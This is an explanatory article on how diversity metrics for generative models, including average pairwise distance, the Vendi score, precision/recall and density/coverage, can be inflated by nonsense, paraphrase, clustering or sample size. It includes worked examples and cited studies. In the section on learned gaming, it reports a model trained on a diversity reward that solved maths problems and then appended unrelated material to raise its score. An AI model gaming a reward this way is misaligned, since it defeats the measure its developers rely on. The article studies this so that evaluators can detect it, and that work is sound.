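# How diversity scores for generative models can be gamed, and how to evaluate diverse outputs

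## What is diversity in generated outputs, and what counts as gaming a score for it?

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, computer code or plans. People often ask a model for several different outputs for one request, and researchers use diversity scores to measure how varied the outputs are. Developers compare models by these scores and sometimes train models to raise them. But a score can go up while the outputs become no more useful, or even less useful.

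Suppose someone asks a route planner for five ways to reach a hospital across a river. One set of answers has five workable routes that all cross the same bridge and differ only in a few side streets. A second set has five routes that share almost no streets, but four are impossible because they go through a building, deep water, a railway tunnel or a bridge that no longer exists. If the distance between two routes is the share of their streets that they don't have in common, the average distance might be 0.2 in the first set and 0.9 in the second. A score that averages distances therefore ranks the second set far higher, while a count of distinct routes that a driver could actually take gives 5 for the first set and 1 for the second. Neither set is what the person wanted, because the second has only one usable route and the routes in the first all fail if the bridge closes.

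Researchers disagree about how a score should treat such a case. *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) argues that quality and diversity are separate properties, and that an image generator should score high on diversity if its images vary widely, even if they are unrealistic. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that diversity without quality is trivial to achieve, because random tokens (the fragments from which language models build text) are maximally diverse but useless. It gives credit for variety only among outputs that meet a quality standard. The disagreement matters little if a developer reports quality and diversity side by side, but it matters a great deal if the developer ranks models by diversity alone or trains on that score, because the impossible routes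 then carry no penalty.

Gaming a diversity score means raising it without raising what it is supposed to measure. Whether the impossible routes count as gaming therefore depends on what someone uses the score to claim. A score of 0.9 correctly describes the spread, but it would be wrong to use it as evidence that the person has more options.

### Basic terms

For a given request, a model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. The outputs drawn from this distribution form a sample set, and the outputs it can produce make up its support. Fowl and colleagues illustrate support by saying that a distribution of images of brown dogs should count as less diverse than one of brown, black and white dogs. A score for a sample set is at best an estimate of the diversity of the distribution behind it. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov,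 2026) shows that the expected values of two common scores grow with the number of samples, so scores for sets of 50 and 5,000 samples are not directly comparable.

To compare two outputs, a program usually turns each into an embedding, a vector that represents the output, and computes the distance between the vectors. Similarity is high when the distance is low. Comparing the raw data instead would give odd results. Fowl and colleagues point out that two moments of static on a television screen differ at almost every pixel but look the same to a viewer.

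The embedding also determines which kind of variety the score measures. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) separates variation in meaning (semantic) from variation in surface form (syntactic) and in tone and register (stylistic). Two polite refusals in different words differ syntactically but not semantically. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) treat this dependence as an advantage. Their score, an effective number of distinct outputs, uses a similarity function supplied by the user, who can therefore specify any form of diversity. The choice of embedding does not always change the result. In *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, two off-the-shelf embedding models gave very similar trade-offs between quality and diversity on open-ended text. That is some reassurance, though two embedding models that agree can still miss the same kinds of variety.

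Fidelity is how realistic the individual outputs are. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, contrast it with diversity, which they define as how much of the real distribution the generated one covers. Scores for fidelity and coverage, such as precision and recall, are reference-based, meaning they compare generated outputs with real data. Reference-free scores use only the generated outputs, and include the Vendi score and the average pairwise distance (APD), which is the mean distance over all pairs in a set. The two kinds of score can easily disagree. For example, four impossible routes add a lot of spread to a set of driving routes but cover nothing that real drivers do.

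Fowl and colleagues make a good case for scores that need no reference dataset. If two companies train face generators on separate proprietary datasets, an outsider should be able to compare the variety of the faces without access to either dataset. Some generators also learn from a single image, and their developers hope the outputs will be more varied than that image.

An output is admissible if it passes the task's test of plausibility, validity or permission. For computer programs, the test can be mechanical. Shypula and colleagues count a program as valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input. For stories, they had to use a language model as judge, which is a much less objective test.

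### Why people want diverse outputs

The simplest reason to want diverse outputs is that they give users a choice. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) note in *Measuring Diversity* that image generators and recommender systems offer varied results so that at least some will fit the user's preference. In molecular design, chemists want to explore the whole space of molecules with a given property and pick the best candidates, which they cannot do if the model keeps generating similar ones. Scientists have a similar need, since the same observation can often support several explanations. Shypula and colleagues add that researchers creating synthetic training data need examples that span a meaningful range.

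Variety also matters during training. Reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical reward for each output and shifts it towards outputs with higher rewards. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, warn that a model whose outputs narrow too early explores less and discovers fewer new strategies. They trained a model on a quality reward alone and asked it 100 times to recommend a city to visit. It named Tokyo 97 times and New York three times.

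The outputs of leading generative models are less diverse than real data. Farnia and colleagues compared the two on several benchmark datasets, and held-out real data scored substantially higher on both of the reference-free diversity scores they used. Developers therefore have good reason to raise their models' scores, and it matters how they do so.

### Three ways to inflate a score

*Outputs move into implausible regions.* Mironov and Prokhorenkova describe the goal of diversity as covering different areas of the space of potentially valid outputs. But the scores they review take only pairwise distances or similarities as input, and these carry no information about validity. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator trained on photographs of hands, which sometimes produces extra, missing or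 deformed fingers, and tried different settings of a method meant to correct these errors. At bad settings, both of their diversity scores kept rising even as the share of malformed hands approached 100%.

*Outputs differ only in wording or padding.* A model can express one idea in five ways, or attach different irrelevant material to the same answer. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), which relies on distances between sentence embeddings, acknowledges that these distances cannot distinguish rewordings of one idea from different ideas. Scores based on word counts can miss copied outputs. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that an entry named Periodic-400 had the highest unigram entropy in its benchmark, 5.93. Unigram entropy is high when a text spreads its use of words evenly over a large vocabulary. Periodic-400 also had a Self-BLEU of 1.000, which indicates complete overlap between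 outputs. Each text used many different words, but the texts were copies of one another. A second entry, Mirror-5000, passed both checks by repeating blocks inside each text.

*Outputs form a few distant clusters.* Mironov and Prokhorenkova place sixteen points in a square with sides of length one. With four points stacked in each corner, each point is at distance 0 from three others, 1 from eight and about 1.41 from four. The APD is then 0.91, the highest value possible for any arrangement. An even four-by-four grid scores 0.71, although it has sixteen distinct positions instead of four. The city experiment had a similar result. When Chen and colleagues added a reward for average distance, the 100 recommendations included New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times, and the rest were Budapest or Barcelona. This is still more varied than Tokyo 97 times, so the reward did increase variety.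 A different reward, based on the volume that the embeddings span, produced eleven cities, though Budapest took 45 of the 100 places.

A test of admissibility works well against impossible routes and six-fingered hands. It helps less with rewording, because every paraphrase of a good answer is also a good answer. It does nothing about clusters, because the outputs in them can all be admissible, as New Orleans and Asheville are both sensible places to visit. Rewording and clusters call for a better measure of difference or a better way of combining the distances into one number.

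### Deliberate, learned and accidental gaming

The same inflated score can arise with or without intent. Gaming is deliberate when someone shapes the outputs to fit a score they know about. Periodic-400 and Mirror-5000 show what such outputs could look like, and producing them does not require a good model, or arguably any model.

A model can learn to game a diversity score without anyone intending it to. When a developer puts the score into the reward, training finds the easiest way to raise it. Chen and colleagues saw this on school mathematics problems, where one part of the reward depended only on the final answer and another on diversity. Their model first gave the correct answer, which secured the first part, and then added random material, which raised the second. In one case, it correctly solved a problem about gold and silver coins and then added an unrelated question about powers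 of five. A plausible reason, given in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), is that on hard problems a reward for correctness is rare and a reward for being different is much easier to get.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested a variant of its training method that rewarded only diversity. Of all the variants, this one had the best diversity scores overall but the lowest accuracy on general benchmarks, and its accuracy collapsed entirely in the mode meant to produce varied answers. The usual defence is a quality gate, which gives credit for diversity only to outputs above a quality threshold. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses one, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* restricts the credit to correct solutions, and *GARDO* (2025) applies the same idea to images so that a model does not produce aberrant ones to raise its score.

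Accidental gaming is probably the easiest kind to miss, because nobody has optimised anything for diversity. One model scores higher than another on the same evaluation because it makes more mistakes. Sobieski and colleagues found this in their main comparison, which used images of hands. Ordinary sampling scored 0.15 on one of their diversity scores, and their corrected method scored 0.13. But annotators had judged 29.3% of the ordinary images malformed, against 9.0% of the corrected ones. When only correct images were compared, in equal numbers, ordinary sampling scored 0.111 and the corrected method 0.114. The judgements came from two annotators and 128 starting points, so small differences mean little, but the apparent advantage of ordinary sampling was gone. Real photographs scored 0.156, so the malformed hands seem to have hidden how much less varied the correct generated hands were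 than real ones.

Shypula and colleagues report a similar reversal for computer programs. They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with models further tuned on human preferences. The base models were much more diverse by embedding distance. The preference-tuned models scored higher once the measure took account of whether programs ran and what they computed, because far more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models trained only on example answers, which partly supports the older finding that preference tuning reduces variety.

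The three cases have different remedies. A developer can fix learned gaming by changing the reward. An evaluator can correct accidental gaming by recalculating the score on the admissible outputs, without changing any model. Someone who games a score on purpose will adapt to whatever check is public, as an entry like Mirror-5000 suggests, so a single published check is a weak defence.

### When the test of plausibility is too narrow

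An admissibility test that is too narrow rejects outputs that are unusual but good, leaving only familiar kinds of diversity. Sobieski and colleagues tried to avoid this error. Before their annotators labelled anything, they looked at 128 real photographs, some with atypical hand and finger positions, so that they would not mistake a rare pose for a deformity.

Reference-based scores can build the same error into the calculation. Fowl and colleagues object that the Fréchet Inception Distance, a widely used score that compares generated images with real ones, assumes that the training data is sufficient. It gives no credit for variety beyond that data. Quality thresholds can have a similar problem. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, a separate model scores each answer, and the threshold depends on how it scored five answers from the model before it was trained for diversity. This is a sensible guard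 against nonsense, but a good answer that the scoring model underrates would get no credit for being different, and the scoring model is most likely to underrate original answers.

How narrow a test should be depends on what makes an output fail. A route planner that accepts only roads other drivers have used would reject a bridge that opened this morning. If it instead checked whether a car can physically and legally get across, it would accept the new bridge and still reject a railway tunnel.

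## Why do scores based on spread reward implausible outputs?

Most reference-free scores are calculated only from the distances or similarities between outputs, which don't show whether the outputs are valid. If four sensible answers and four strings of gibberish have the same distances between them, every such score gives the two sets the same value. If the gibberish is further apart, it usually scores higher. The formulas treat outliers, clusters and duplicates differently, which matters in practice, but none of them accounts for validity.

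### Average pairwise distance

For n outputs, with d(i, j) as the distance between outputs i and j, the average pairwise distance is

APD = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs with i < j.

If four outputs lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, their six pairwise distances add up to 10, so the APD is 1.67. Moving the last output to position 30 raises the sum to 91 and the APD to 15.17. The score is now about nine times higher, and the whole increase comes from one output, which could be useless, such as a route that passes through a building.

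A bounded distance avoids such extreme values by limiting how much one output can add to the score. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) scores pools of 150 ideas from language models mainly by APD. Its distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it cannot exceed 2. But an unrelated output still adds more than a sensible alternative does.

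APD also favours clusters, as in the square with four points stacked in each corner. On a line from 0 to 1, two points at each end have an APD of 0.67, while four evenly spaced points have an APD of 0.56. Four points have three gaps between neighbours. Three pairs of points span each outer gap, but four pairs span the middle one, so length in the middle gap adds more to APD. APD is therefore largest when the outer gaps are zero and the middle gap takes up the whole line.

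Cosine distance has a similar weakness. If every embedding has length one, the APD is n / (n − 1) × (1 − m²), where n is the number of embeddings and m is the length of their average. Two sets with the same n and m therefore get the same score, even if one consists of a few tight clusters and the other is evenly spread.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures, including APD. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one property increased: the number of groups, how evenly the items were divided among them, or how far apart the groups were. They checked whether each measure ranked the five datasets correctly. APD did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct ranking roughly halved on sentences from Wikipedia, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.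 Graph Entropy did best on the Wikipedia sentences, with an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score.

This is good evidence that APD measures variety among ordinary texts poorly. But the benchmark contains no nonsense, so it can't show whether nonsense would inflate the better measures' scores. A measure that correctly rises when groups of sentences move further apart will also rise when one of the distant groups is gibberish.

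### Distinct n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams, so it needs no embedding. For example, the answers "take the north bridge", "take the south bridge" and "take the old ferry" contain nine two-word sequences. Seven of these are different because "take the" occurs three times, so the score is 7/9, or about 0.78.

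Shuffling the words can give "bridge north take the", "the take south bridge" and "ferry take old the". All nine two-word sequences are different, so the score is 1, the maximum. The vocabulary hasn't changed, but the answers are now useless. Fowl and colleagues warned in 2020 that random word swaps and synonyms can change scores of this kind without adding new meaning to the texts.

Paraphrases have the same effect. "Cross by the north bridge" and "drive over the northern river crossing" share no two-word sequence, so they also score 1, even though both describe the same route. The score does detect verbatim repetition between texts, so it is useful as a check for copying that takes little computation.

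### The determinant of a similarity matrix

A similarity matrix has one row and one column for each output. Each entry gives the similarity of two outputs, typically 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The determinant of this matrix is the square of the volume that the embeddings span. For two outputs with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0 when they are identical, 0.19 when their similarity is 0.9, and 1 when they are unrelated.

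The determinant fixes the clustering problem, at least for exact duplicates. If two embeddings are identical, the shape the set spans is flat and has no volume. A set that maximises APD by stacking outputs at the corners therefore scores 0. The volume-based reward that Chen and colleagues used to get more varied city recommendations relies on the same property.

However, Friedman and Dieng point out that the determinant is 0 whenever a set contains any duplicate, so sixteen outputs with one repeated pair score the same as sixteen copies of one output.

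The determinant can also increase when outputs become more similar. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example with three outputs, in which the third has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.7 to the second. Raising the similarity between the first and second from 0.2 to 0.3 should make the set less diverse, but the determinant increases from 0.278 to 0.312. At a similarity of 0.2, the first two embeddings point so far apart that the third lies close to the plane between them. Bringing the first two closer together moves the third farther from that plane, which increases the volume the three embeddings span.

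### The Vendi score and its order

The Vendi score uses the same matrix divided by n. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as proportions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) prove in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that when outputs fall into groups whose members are identical to each other and unrelated to everything else, each non-zero eigenvalue is the share of outputs in one group. Three copies of a sensible answer and one unrelated string of gibberish therefore have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a Vendi score of about 1.75. Four copies of the sensible answer would score 1. Four strings of gibberish, all unrelated to each other, have four eigenvalues of 0.25 and reach the maximum score of 4.

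The Vendi score always lies between 1 and the number of outputs, so no single output can raise it ninefold in a set of four. It also shows large differences in variety more clearly than average dissimilarity does. When the number of equally common, unrelated groups in a large sample doubles from ten to twenty, the average dissimilarity rises only from about 0.90 to about 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20.

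Friedman and Dieng use coloured shapes to show a further advantage of the Vendi score. Suppose two items have a similarity of 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. A set with a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square has the same APD, 0.67, as a set with two red circles and two blue squares. The Vendi score is 2.83 for the first set and 2 for the second, because shape and colour vary independently in the first but always change together in the second.

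Pasarkar and Dieng generalise the score with a parameter q, called the order:

Vendi score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1 / (1 − q)).

The ordinary score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Lowering q gives more weight to rare kinds of output relative to common ones. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which makes it very sensitive to duplicates. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity, since the ordinary score can fail to reflect rare groups, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

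Lower orders give more weight to rare outputs, which is sensible when those outputs are good. But a lone string of gibberish is also rare, so the setting that is best at finding rare but valid ideas also rewards nonsense the most. For the set with three identical answers and one string of gibberish, the score rises from 1.33 at infinite order to 1.75 at order 1 and 1.97 at order 0.1.

### Why a better formula does not solve the problem

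The table below applies three of the scores to sets of three outputs. Each pair of sensible answers has a similarity of 0.5, gibberish has a similarity of 0 to every other output, and distance is one minus similarity.

| Set | APD | Determinant | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sensible answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.38 |
| Two sensible answers, one string of gibberish | 0.83 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Three strings of gibberish | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

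All three scores rise each time gibberish replaces a sensible answer. Sensible answers to the same request usually have something in common, which gibberish doesn't need to share.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova set out three conditions for a good diversity measure. The score should rise whenever any distance between outputs increases (monotonicity) and whenever a new output replaces a duplicate (uniqueness), and it should change smoothly as distances change (continuity). None of the existing measures they reviewed meets all three. APD fails on uniqueness, while the determinant and the Vendi score fail on both uniqueness and monotonicity. They constructed two measures that meet all three conditions, but these take too long to compute for most practical purposes.

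Even a fast version of these measures would reward implausible outputs. Monotonicity requires the score to rise when an output moves away from all the others, wherever it goes. If a workable route is replaced by an impossible one that has less in common with the rest, the score must rise. This is reasonable for a measure of spread alone, but plausibility then has to be accounted for in some other way. One option is to build it into the formula, as the quality-weighted Vendi score does.

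### The embedding determines what counts as different

Besides the embedding, someone has to choose the similarity function, or kernel. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) computes Vendi scores for images from features designed to ignore photometric changes, such as differences in lighting, but to respond to changes in content and composition. Under this kernel, one scene in ten kinds of light should count as little more than one image. That suits someone who wants different scenes, but not a photographer who wants to compare lighting.

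Su and colleagues found that measures computed from an embedding of writing style could not detect differences in topic, as expected. Surprisingly, results also differed between embeddings meant to capture meaning. With one of these models, APD was weak at detecting both the number of groups and their balance. With another it was reasonable at both, and with a third it was strong on balance but weak on the number of groups.

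Rankings are sometimes more stable. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recalculates its Vendi scores with five embedding models, and its own method ranks first with each. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual embedding. The extra variety still may not be useful, since all five models could place an irrelevant idea far from the others.

The embedding also affects how much nonsense can raise the score. If it places gibberish strings in very different directions, four of them can approach a Vendi score of 4. If it places all gibberish in one region, the four strings count as little more than one output, although a single string among sensible answers could still look very different. An evaluator can test this by adding nonsense to a set of good outputs and recalculating the score.

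### Larger samples get higher scores

The Vendi score also tends to rise with sample size, which can mislead even when every output is good. Suppose a model produces two unrelated answers, each half of the time. Its true Vendi score is 2. A sample of one output always scores 1. A sample of two scores 1 if the outputs match and 2 if they differ, so the average is 1.5. For samples of three, the average is 1.67. The average rises even though the model hasn't changed, because larger samples are more likely to include both answers.

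Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. They remove one output at random from a sample of n + 1. The matrix for the remaining n outputs, averaged over every output that could be removed, equals the matrix for the full sample. Entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies. The larger sample therefore scores at least as high on average.

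The shortfall is greatest for the most varied models. If a model produces 1,024 equally common, unrelated kinds of output, a sample of 20,000 outputs gives a score about 2.5% too low, but with 16,384 kinds the score is more than a third too low. For real images, Farnia and colleagues found that Vendi scores were still rising at 20,000 samples, about the largest number for which they could compute the score exactly.

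The second score in their comparison of real and generated images was RKE (Rényi Kernel Entropy), the Vendi score of order 2. The table shows the real images' scores and the highest score any generator achieved on ImageNet (general photographs), FFHQ (faces) and LSUN-Bedroom (bedrooms).

| Dataset | Vendi, real images | Vendi, best generator | RKE, real images | RKE, best generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
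| ImageNet | 2533.93 | 2279.73 | 36.82 | 34.13 |
| FFHQ | 512.84 | 343.63 | 14.46 | 10.78 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 274.90 | 239.00 | 11.60 | 10.23 |

These tables don't list sample sizes, so the individual values are hard to interpret. In another comparison in the same paper, real ImageNet images have a Vendi score of 1747.60 instead of 2533.93, while their RKE is almost unchanged at 36.37. The most likely explanation is a different sample size. The main result does not depend on these values, because Farnia and colleagues also plotted scores at matched sample sizes, averaged over five random subsets at each size, and the generated images scored below the real ones at every size. With three other embeddings, the real images always scored at least as high as the generated ones.

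They suggest that limited training data contributes to this gap between real and generated images, because a finite training set contains less variety than the world it comes from. When they trained one image generator, StyleGAN-XL, on different amounts of ImageNet, its Vendi score was 2203.39 with the full dataset, 1432.20 with half of it and 255.44 with a tenth. This supports their explanation but doesn't show how much of the gap is due to limited data.

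When two sets differ in size, an evaluator can draw many random subsets of the smaller size from the larger set and average their scores. Ibrahim and colleagues use this kind of repeated subsampling, called rarefaction, to see how diversity builds up within their pools of 150 ideas. The same precaution applies after removing inadmissible outputs, because a model that fails more often has fewer outputs left, which by itself tends to lower its Vendi score.

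Comparing samples of equal size does not remove the problem entirely. In samples of 100, a model with 1,024 equally common kinds of output would score about 94, and one with 16,384 kinds would score just under 100. The comparison is fair, but the scores differ by only about six points when the second model has 16 times as many kinds of output.

Other scores respond differently to sample size. The expected APD of independent outputs is the same for every sample size, which is an advantage. Adding an output never raises the determinant. If all outputs have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, the determinant is 0.50 for three outputs and about 0.01 for ten. The distinct n-gram score also tends to fall as a set grows, because common phrases recur.

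### The case for reference-free scores

Pasarkar and Dieng think scores that need no training data will matter more as developers keep more of their datasets private. They found that Vendi scores correlated strongly with many existing measures of memorisation and coverage that do need training data. An outsider could therefore use Vendi scores to look for signs of copying in a model whose training data is secret.

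Fowl and colleagues add that a model should not be able to get the best possible diversity score by memorising its training data. A score that measures similarity to the training data can reward memorisation. Reference-free scores neither reward nor penalise copying itself. A model that copies a small or repetitive dataset will score badly, but a program that returned random photographs from ImageNet would probably score about as high as the real images in the table above, and therefore higher than every generator.

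Supporters of reference-free scores recommend pairing them with a measure of quality. Friedman and Dieng do so for the Vendi score, and Pasarkar and Dieng for their whole family of scores. Fowl and colleagues tested their own diversity score on BigGAN, an image generator with a setting that trades image quality for variety, and the score correctly ranked three levels of this setting by variety. A developer who reported only that score could therefore improve it by turning the setting up and accepting worse images, but a separate quality score should reveal the decline.

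More spread does not always mean lower quality. Farnia and colleagues steered an image generator towards a higher Vendi score, which rose from 603.68 to 672.24. The Fréchet distance between its images and real ones improved, falling from 422.15 to 328.16. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked three language models for ideas that would stand out from other likely responses, both APD and the average quality score went up for all three.

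The quality measure must detect the kind of failure that raises the diversity score. For advertising slogans, Ibrahim and colleagues measured quality by how rarely a slogan reused phrases from other slogans, a test that gibberish would pass easily. Because they recognised that this measure was less standard than the others, they also checked their results with a language model as judge and with the slogans left out.

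An average quality score can also stay high when a few bad outputs account for most of the measured diversity. Suppose a model gives the same good answer 20 times, and we replace one of the 20 with unrelated gibberish. The share of good answers only falls from 100% to 95%, but the ordinary Vendi score rises from 1 to 1.22, and the score of order 0.1 rises from 1 to 1.85. Someone who saw a quality of 95% and a diversity of 1.85 could easily conclude that the model had almost two good answers.

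## How do precision, recall, density and coverage use real data, and where can they be fooled?

The simplest way to use real data is to calculate its diversity score and treat that as a target. *Establishing a Unified Evaluation Framework for Human Motion Generation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for APD, because an untrained generator can produce random movements with a higher APD than real ones. A score far above the target is a warning sign. But a generator could still hit the target with many near-identical movements and a few absurd ones.

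Precision, recall, density and coverage compare generated data with real data more closely, because they depend on where the generated samples lie relative to the real ones. Precision and density measure fidelity, while recall and coverage measure diversity. All four estimate a distribution's support from a limited number of samples, and most of their weaknesses come from that estimate.

### Precision and recall as a curve

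*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compared two generators of handwritten digits that both had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 49. One produced good images of only some digits, and the other produced poor images of all ten. FID could not distinguish these failures because it is a single number.

They therefore split the comparison in two. Let P be the distribution of real samples and Q the distribution of generated ones. Q has precision α at recall β if the two distributions share a common part μ, such that

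P = βμ + (1 − β)ν₁ and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν₂.

Here ν₁ is the part of the real data that the generator misses, and ν₂ is the part of its output that counts as noise. Many pairs of α and β usually satisfy these equations, so the result is a curve. To estimate it, a program takes the following steps:

1. Embed the real and generated samples with a pre-trained network.
2. Pool them and sort them into 20 clusters of nearby points.
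3. For each cluster c, record the share of all real samples, P(c), and of all generated samples, Q(c), that fall into it.
4. For many values of a weight λ, compute α = Σ min(λP(c), Q(c)) and β = Σ min(P(c), Q(c)/λ), summed over the clusters.
5. Repeat the clustering, which is partly random, and average the curves.

Suppose that half of the real photographs show cats and half show dogs, but 90% of the generated ones show cats. With one cluster for each animal, λ = 1 gives a precision and a recall of 0.6. At λ = 1.8, precision is 1 and recall is 0.56, which corresponds to generating too few dogs. At λ = 0.2, precision is 0.2 and recall is 1, which corresponds to generating too many cats. Both descriptions are correct, and the curve includes the scores for each.

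The highest precision on the curve is the share of generated samples inside the real support, and the highest recall is the share of real samples inside the generated support. Both are 1 in the example because the generator produces at least some cats and some dogs, so neither value reflects the imbalance.

### Neighbourhoods instead of clusters

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, estimated these two highest values directly. They had found a problem with the cluster method when testing StyleGAN, a face generator, with different amounts of truncation. Truncation keeps a generator close to its average output, which makes the images better but less varied. As they reduced truncation, precision should have fallen and recall should have risen, but both rose when measured with the cluster method. They suspect that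 truncation packs the generated images so tightly that some clusters contain no real images, which makes the measured precision wrongly low.

Their own method estimates the two supports separately:

1. Embed equal numbers of real and generated images. They used 50,000 of each.
2. Around each real sample, draw a ball whose radius is the distance to its kth nearest real neighbour. Together, these balls are the estimated real support.
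3. Draw balls around the generated samples in the same way, using the distances between generated samples.
4. Count how many samples of each kind lie inside the other kind's balls.

For N real samples and M generated ones, the scores are

precision = (generated samples inside at least one real ball) / M

recall = (real samples inside at least one generated ball) / N.

A small k leaves gaps in the estimated support, and a large k makes the support too big, so raising k tends to raise both precision and recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 because it usually kept the scores away from 0 and 1 in their tests.

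The new scores separated cases that FID could not. One version of StyleGAN produced good faces with limited variety, and another produced varied faces that were nearly all bad. The two had similar FID scores, but the second had much lower precision.

However, the radius of a ball depends on how far away a sample's neighbours are, so an isolated sample gets a very large ball. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that when they replaced a random subset of StyleGAN's internal inputs with the average input, recall rose slightly even though many of the images became the same. They explain in a footnote that the estimated support becomes less accurate where samples are sparse. *M3-Score* (2026) describes the same effect for a generator that stops producing some kinds of image. The remaining images lie further apart, so their balls grow, and recall can rise even though the images are less diverse.

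Real outliers cause a similar problem for precision. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues discarded the larger half of the real balls for a separate score that rates individual images. They kept all the balls for precision because they expected few generated samples to land in the sparse regions that the large balls cover. That is reasonable for an ordinary generator, but it doesn't protect against one that produces most of its samples there.

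### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements that draw balls only around real samples, with the same radii as before:

density = (total number of real balls that contain each generated sample, summed over the generated samples) / (kM)

coverage = (real samples whose ball contains at least one generated sample) / N.

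Density replaces precision and counts how many real samples' balls contain each generated sample. Where real samples are common, many of their balls overlap, so a generated sample there counts several times, while one near an isolated real outlier may lie in only one ball and count once. In an example from Naeem and colleagues, generated samples crowd around a real outlier, and precision is 100% while density is 60%.

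Coverage replaces recall and uses balls only around real samples, so an unrealistic output cannot expand the region that counts as covered. This also saves time, because an evaluator can compute the balls once and reuse them for every generator.

Naeem and colleagues could also calculate what a perfect generator should score. A real sample is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours, among all the other real and generated samples, are all real. If the generated and real distributions are identical and both sets are large and equal in size, each of these neighbours is real with a probability of about one half, so the expected coverage is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, whatever the type of data. A similar argument gives an expected density of exactly 1.

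Developers can choose k based on the expected coverage of a perfect generator. Naeem and colleagues wanted this to be above 0.95, so they used k = 5 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated samples, which gives 0.969.

They found no such formula for precision and recall. When they compared two sets of samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage was 0.97. A developer who saw a recall of 0.67 could easily conclude that the generator was missing a third of the real data.

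### How one absurd sample changes the scores

Suppose the real samples are at 0.1, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the generated samples are at 0 and 0.2, and k = 1. We then add an unrealistic generated sample at 100.

| Score | Generated samples: 0 and 0.2 | Generated samples: 0, 0.2 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 1 |
| Density | 1.5 | 1 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The real balls run from −0.8 to 1, from 0.1 to 1.9, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. The generated sample at 0 lies only in the first ball, and the one at 0.2 lies in the first two. So precision is 1, density is 3/2, and coverage is 2/4. The two generated balls run from −0.2 to 0.2 and from 0 to 0.4. They contain only the real sample at 0.1, so recall is 1/4.

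The new sample at 100 has its nearest generated neighbour at 0.2, so its ball has a radius of 99.8 and runs from 0.2 to 199.8. The ball contains the real samples at 1, 2 and 3, so recall rises to 1, its maximum, even though the generator still produces nothing near 2 or 3.

The new sample does not raise any of the other scores. It lies outside every real ball, so coverage stays at 0.5. Precision falls to 2/3 because one of the three generated samples is now outside the real support. Density falls to 3/3 = 1 because the same three memberships are now divided among three samples. But we would also expect a density of 1 from a perfect generator, so someone who saw only this value would not notice a problem.

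An outlier inflates recall only if some real samples are closer to it than any other generated sample is. If we put the absurd sample at −100 instead, its nearest generated neighbour is at 0, so its ball runs from −200 to 0. This ball contains no real samples, so recall stays at 0.25.

### Outliers and missing modes in experiments

Naeem and colleagues tested the same effect with Gaussian distributions in 64 dimensions. They kept the real distribution centred on 0 and moved the centre of the generated one from −1 to 1 in every dimension. Without outliers, all four scores fell as the two distributions moved apart, as they should.

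They then added a single generated outlier on the positive side. Once the generated distribution had moved below −0.4, recall began to rise, even though the match was getting worse. This happened because the outlier's ball had grown to include the real samples, which now lay between the outlier and the other generated samples. With a single real outlier, precision began to rise when the generated distribution moved above 0.5. In both cases, density and coverage stayed close to their values without the outlier.

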